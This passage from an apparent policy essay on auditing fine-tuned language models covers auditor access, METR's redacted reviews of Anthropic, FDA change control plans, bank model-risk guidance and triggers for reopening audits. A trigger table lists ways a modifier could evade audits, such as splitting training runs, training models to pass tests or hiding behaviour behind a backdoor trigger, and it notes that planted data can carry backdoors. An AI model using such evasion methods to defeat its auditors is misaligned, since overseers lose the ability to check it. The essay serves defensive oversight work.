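- keep the exact original and the firm's adapter until the audit is over;
- confirm the hash of the training file it received, the settings it used, and any examples it added or removed;
- run the auditor's chosen comparisons on its own servers and return the results;
- let the auditor send harmful test requests without suspending the firm's account.

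For the last item, Hurel and colleagues suggest "safe harbour" clauses, which protect researchers who test a model in good faith. The auditor should choose the comparisons, because the provider might prefer not to learn that its original model or its training service is at fault.

A small customer has little power to demand any of this, especially after it has uploaded its data and built a product, so it would be better to settle the terms before fine-tuning. A provider could also build one standard set of comparisons and offer it to every customer, which would cost much less than negotiating each audit separately.

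If the provider refuses, the auditor can still report on the data and on the model's answers. But the auditor should state that the provider imposed the restriction, so that readers don't blame the firm for withholding something it never had.

### What the auditor sees and what the public sees

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are the best recent example of the problems that withholding material causes. The reviews cover a developer's own models and research, not a customer's fine-tune, but any auditor who sees more than it can publish will face the same problems.

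In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of a report that Anthropic had written in August (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked only from the internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

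METR had much better access for its November study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

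METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could see the conclusion but little of the evidence behind it. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the material.

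The redactions prevented readers from checking METR's work. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other specialists might have helped if they had been able to see it.

A small change in wording can also mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version its central estimate was just under two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk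 Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A modifier could do the same with a safety test. If the support firm's auditor found that refusals had fallen from 92% to 82%, the firm could truthfully publish that its model "still refuses most harmful requests".

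METR's contract for the November work made Anthropic's redactions less damaging by letting METR disclose that they existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An earlier review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that no redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where noted. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), from May, concerns a report that relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

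Auditors of modified models should insist on a similar right before they start the audit. The published report should state whether each conclusion depends on hidden evidence, what kind of evidence that is, and who decided to hide it. The modifier should be able to remove trade secrets and personal data from the report, but not to remove the auditor's conclusions or conceal that something is missing.

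Such a contract doesn't make the auditor independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time and that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work. However, METR accepts free use of the companies' models and depends on their goodwill for access. According to the Japanese report on the October arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, which answers part of the objection. Giving the auditor access for a fixed term, with the right to announce that the company had ended it early, would answer more of it.

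*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The support firm could also offer it to large business customers under a confidentiality agreement, since they have the most to lose if the model leaks their data. The firm could probably publish most of the report, because refusal rates and descriptions of the model's behaviour reveal little about how the firm built it.

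## Which later changes should reopen an audit?

An audit report describes only one version of a model. If the support firm passes its audit in January and retrains its model on new conversations in February, its customers are then using weights that nobody outside the firm has examined. A full audit every month would cost far more than the training. A cheaper arrangement, which the US regulator of medical devices already uses, is to agree in advance which changes a company may make and which tests each new version must pass. The full review then reopens only if a version fails a test or the company makes a change outside the agreement. For a language model, the tests must also look for harm that nobody expected the change to cause.

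### How small changes add up

A finding about one version may not hold for the next, even if the modifier changes very little. Fraser and colleagues found that trivial differences in the fine-tuning setup could change safety results considerably, and 100 bad conversations in February's data could be enough to plant a backdoor.

Gradual decline is harder to notice than a sudden failure. Suppose the model audited in January refuses 460 of 500 harmful requests, or 92%. The February model answers 20 requests that the January model refused and refuses 10 that the January model answered, so its refusal rate is 90%. That 2-point fall has a margin of error of 2.1 points, so it could be due to chance. If the same thing happens every month, no comparison with the previous month will show a clear change, but by the following January the refusal rate will be 68%. An auditor who compares that model with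 the audited one will find a fall of 24 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

The weights can drift in the same way. If the firm starts each fine-tune from the previous month's merged weights, the total weight difference after a year is a sum:

ΔW(total) = ΔW(1) + ΔW(2) + … + ΔW(12)

Each rank-16 update contains at most 16 patterns, but the sum of 12 such updates can contain 192. If the updates are equally large, their sum is 12 times the size of one update when they all have the same direction, and about 3.5 times (the square root of 12) when their directions are unrelated.

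The firm can avoid this build-up by starting from the developer's release every month and training a new adapter on all the conversations it wants to keep. An auditor can then check the current model by rerunning one fine-tune instead of twelve. Even with a year of conversations, that would take one chip about 11 hours. The model's behaviour could still drift as the data changes, so the firm would need to compare each version with the audited one.

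### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software that uses AI, before they are sold. A manufacturer generally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets manufacturers instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Changes that follow an FDA-authorized plan don't need a new submission, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains.

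FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes three parts that a plan should contain. The current version, reissued in August 2025, keeps all three. One example in the 2024 text illustrates them with a hypothetical company that sells intensive-care software. The software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the company wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms.

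The **description of modifications** lists each planned change. Here, the false alarm rate must fall, while the share of real emergencies detected must stay within a set margin of the original device's. FDA recommends that the company list a limited number of specific changes that it can test. The company should also state how often it expects to update the software, whether updates install automatically and whether every hospital gets the same updates.

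In the **modification protocol**, the company explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with pass marks fixed in advance. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which would expose a slow decline like the one in the support firm's refusals. If a version fails, the company should record the failure and withhold that version. It may test again only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. FDA also suggests that companies explain how they would stop anyone from maliciously adding or deleting training data, and whether they could return to an earlier version.

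In the **impact assessment**, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reports that FDA recently authorized software for planning cancer treatment, apparently GE HealthCare's MIM Contour. FDA recommends that the public documents for such products summarize the planned changes, tests and performance requirements, but companies can omit trade secrets. Other countries may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized a document on how to do so.

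### What needs a new submission?

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the August 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission. Under the 2024 version, a significant change is likely to need one if the plan doesn't list it, or if it is listed but the company doesn't follow the protocol.

FDA's hypothetical examples illustrate both cases. One company has a plan for running its skin-lesion software on more smartphones, but it needs a new submission to use a heat-sensing camera or to offer the software directly to patients instead of doctors. Another company makes a planned improvement to software that recommends ventilator settings. It also needs a new submission, because it judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

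A change to the plan itself usually needs a submission too. A company that departs from its plan may be selling a device that is legally "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can respond with measures such as seizure.

But FDA doesn't examine each update made under a plan. If the company later resubmits the device for another reason, it should summarize those updates, but FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again, so the arrangement depends on companies following their own protocols. An outside auditor could check whether a company did so by asking for the record of every version, including those that failed.

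### Can a plan cover a general-purpose model?

Pre-approved plans suit devices like the patient monitor because their tasks are narrow and their mistakes are easy to count. The company can set a pass mark before training and measure the result afterwards. Setting the mark early also makes it harder to lower after a disappointing result.

General-purpose models are less predictable. For example, a plan to improve a coding assistant would probably not have included a test for the emergent misalignment that training on insecure code can cause.

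Even a narrow device can change unexpectedly. In another version of FDA's patient-monitor example, the company retrains the software to detect more emergencies and discovers that it can now predict them. The company wants to advertise this ability, but its protocol has no method for testing predictions, so the company needs to make a new submission. It had a commercial reason to report the new ability, whereas companies have less reason to look for new ways their models could cause harm.

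In August, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, saying they may introduce risks that earlier AI devices did not. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* lists some of these risks, including unclear limits on intended use and limited visibility into foundation models made by other companies. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) adds that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own.

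Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is not guidance. Some of the paper's 26 questions are about master files for foundation models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that other companies can refer to in their submissions, so a device maker could rely on facts about the original model without seeing them. A similar file would help auditors of fine-tuned models, since modifiers often know little about how the original was trained.

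These objections are a good reason to test more widely, but plans can still be useful for language models. A plan can restrict the data and training method, and require tests on subjects the modifier never meant to affect. Those tests could miss a backdoor whether they are run under the plan or in a new audit, so somebody still has to read each month's training data.

### How banks handle changing models

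US banks have long had to manage models that change, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. From 2011, supervisors' main guidance was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies also withdrew older material, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

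The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank generally validates a model before first using it, checking that it performs as expected and identifying its limitations. How often the bank revalidates the model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. Between validations, the bank monitors the model's performance and compares its outputs with actual outcomes. If the bank wants to use the model for a new purpose, it should consider further analysis.

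Supervisors also expect a bank that customizes a vendor's model to document, justify and evaluate its adjustments as part of validation. The same rule would be sensible for fine-tunes, but the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it wouldn't cover a bank's fine-tuned language model. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on such models.

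Banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing. Under SR 26-2, an effective inventory has enough information to show the risks of each model and of all of them together. Combined risk matters because models that share data can fail together. If the support firm trained ten adapters on the same conversations, one batch of planted conversations could affect all ten.

The Federal Reserve's guidance doesn't specify a change log, so an auditor would have to ask for one. Supervisors won't criticize banks merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

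### How long should a finding last?

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes checking different parts of a company at different intervals:

| What the auditor checks | When |
|---|---|
| Governance and safety culture, which change slowly | In periodic in-depth reviews |
| Major changes, such as new releases, and serious incidents | When they happen |
| API behaviour and system settings, which can change at any time | Continuously, with automated tools |

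Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds.

For the support firm, a finding that the product blocks 98% of harmful requests might depend on particular weights, a particular system prompt and a working output filter. If the firm switches off the filter, the finding should lapse even though the weights haven't changed. A finding about who can read customers' conversations could remain valid through several rounds of retraining. Giving each finding its own expiry conditions is therefore better than issuing a single certificate, which would have to either lapse after every small change or stay valid after some of its findings had become false.

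A finding can lapse automatically only if somebody notices the change. The firm could report a hash of each new version, and the auditor could check that the hash matches the model customers are using.

### Five possible triggers

The table compares five kinds of change that could reopen an audit. The entries are judgements based on how fine-tuning works and on the experiments with modified models, not results from testing the triggers.

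| Trigger | How to measure it | How a modifier could evade it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Easy, from training logs and cloud bills | Split the training into several runs | Small fine-tunes and direct edits to the weights |
| Size of the weight difference | Easy with both sets of weights | Train with a penalty for large changes | A small change with serious effects |
| New kind of data | Moderately easy with the full dataset | Mix the new data with the old and give it the same label | Harmful examples that resemble the old data |
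| Change of purpose | Moderately easy, from contracts, instructions and sales material | Describe the purpose very broadly from the start | Any change that leaves the purpose the same |
| Change in behaviour | Harder, because somebody has to design and run good tests | Train the model to pass the tests, or hide the behaviour behind a trigger | Anything the tests don't cover |

Compute is the weakest trigger for small modifiers. Even if the compute from its monthly fine-tunes were added together, the firm would take about 42,000 years to reach the EU's one-third threshold.

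An auditor can measure the relative size of a weight difference by squaring and adding its entries, doing the same for the earlier weights, and comparing the two:

relative size = √(sum of squared changes / sum of squared earlier weights)

The difference between a model's weights before and after a change is a poor guide to harm. Quantization slightly changes almost every weight, often with little effect on behaviour, while a small adapter can remove a model's refusals. The weight difference is more useful for checking whether the firm made the change it declared.

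The type of training data is a better trigger for reopening an audit because it strongly affects how the model will behave, and the auditor can act on it before training starts. Behaviour tests measure harm more directly, but only after training. An auditor should use both, because an organization hiding harmful training data would have to disguise the examples and keep their effects from showing up in the tests.

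A change of purpose needs its own trigger because it may not involve any training. If the personnel department starts using the support model to rank job applicants, the earlier audit won't have tested whether the model ranks them fairly.

### If the support firm retrains every month

The firm and its auditor could agree on a plan for routine updates. Each month, the firm would start from the same original release, add conversations from the same ticket system and use the same training settings. Before training, it would give the auditor a hash of the data. Afterwards, it would test refusals, customer privacy and behaviour unrelated to support, partly with questions the auditor had kept secret until then.

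| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| A routine update passes every test | The firm releases it and sends the auditor the results |
| An update fails a test | The firm keeps the previous version in service and the auditor investigates |
| The firm adds conversations written by another model | The auditor examines that model's history and the new data before training |
| The firm switches to a new release of the original model | The auditor reopens every finding about the model |
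| The model gains the ability to issue refunds | The auditor tests the whole system again, especially for false promises and fraud |
| The firm uses the model to rank job applicants | The firm needs a separate audit for that purpose |
| The model reveals a customer's address | The auditor reopens the privacy findings immediately |
| A year passes | The auditor reviews the firm's records and practices in depth |

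The plan should set the largest acceptable decline in refusals and, as in FDA's patient-monitor example, require the firm to show that the true decline is smaller. If a version failed only when the test showed a clear decline, the firm could avoid failing by running a small test with a wide margin of error.

Suppose the refusal rate may fall no more than 5 points below the audited version's. In February, it has fallen by 2 points with a margin of error of 2.1, so the true fall is probably no more than 4.1 points and the model passes. By March, the fall is 4 points. If the model now answers 30 requests that the audited version refused and refuses 10 that the audited version answered, the margin is 2.5 points. The true fall could be as large as 6.5 points, so the model fails. The firm would stop the decline in its second month instead of discovering a 24-point fall after a year.

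To look for a backdoor, the auditor also has to check the new conversations. An AI auditor like the one Egler and colleagues tested is cheap enough to run every month, although theirs missed many harmful fine-tunes. If the firm retrains on its old conversations each month, a planted batch will stay in the data, giving the auditor another chance to find it. But an auditor that uses the same model and method every time may repeat the same mistake, so the firm should occasionally change both.
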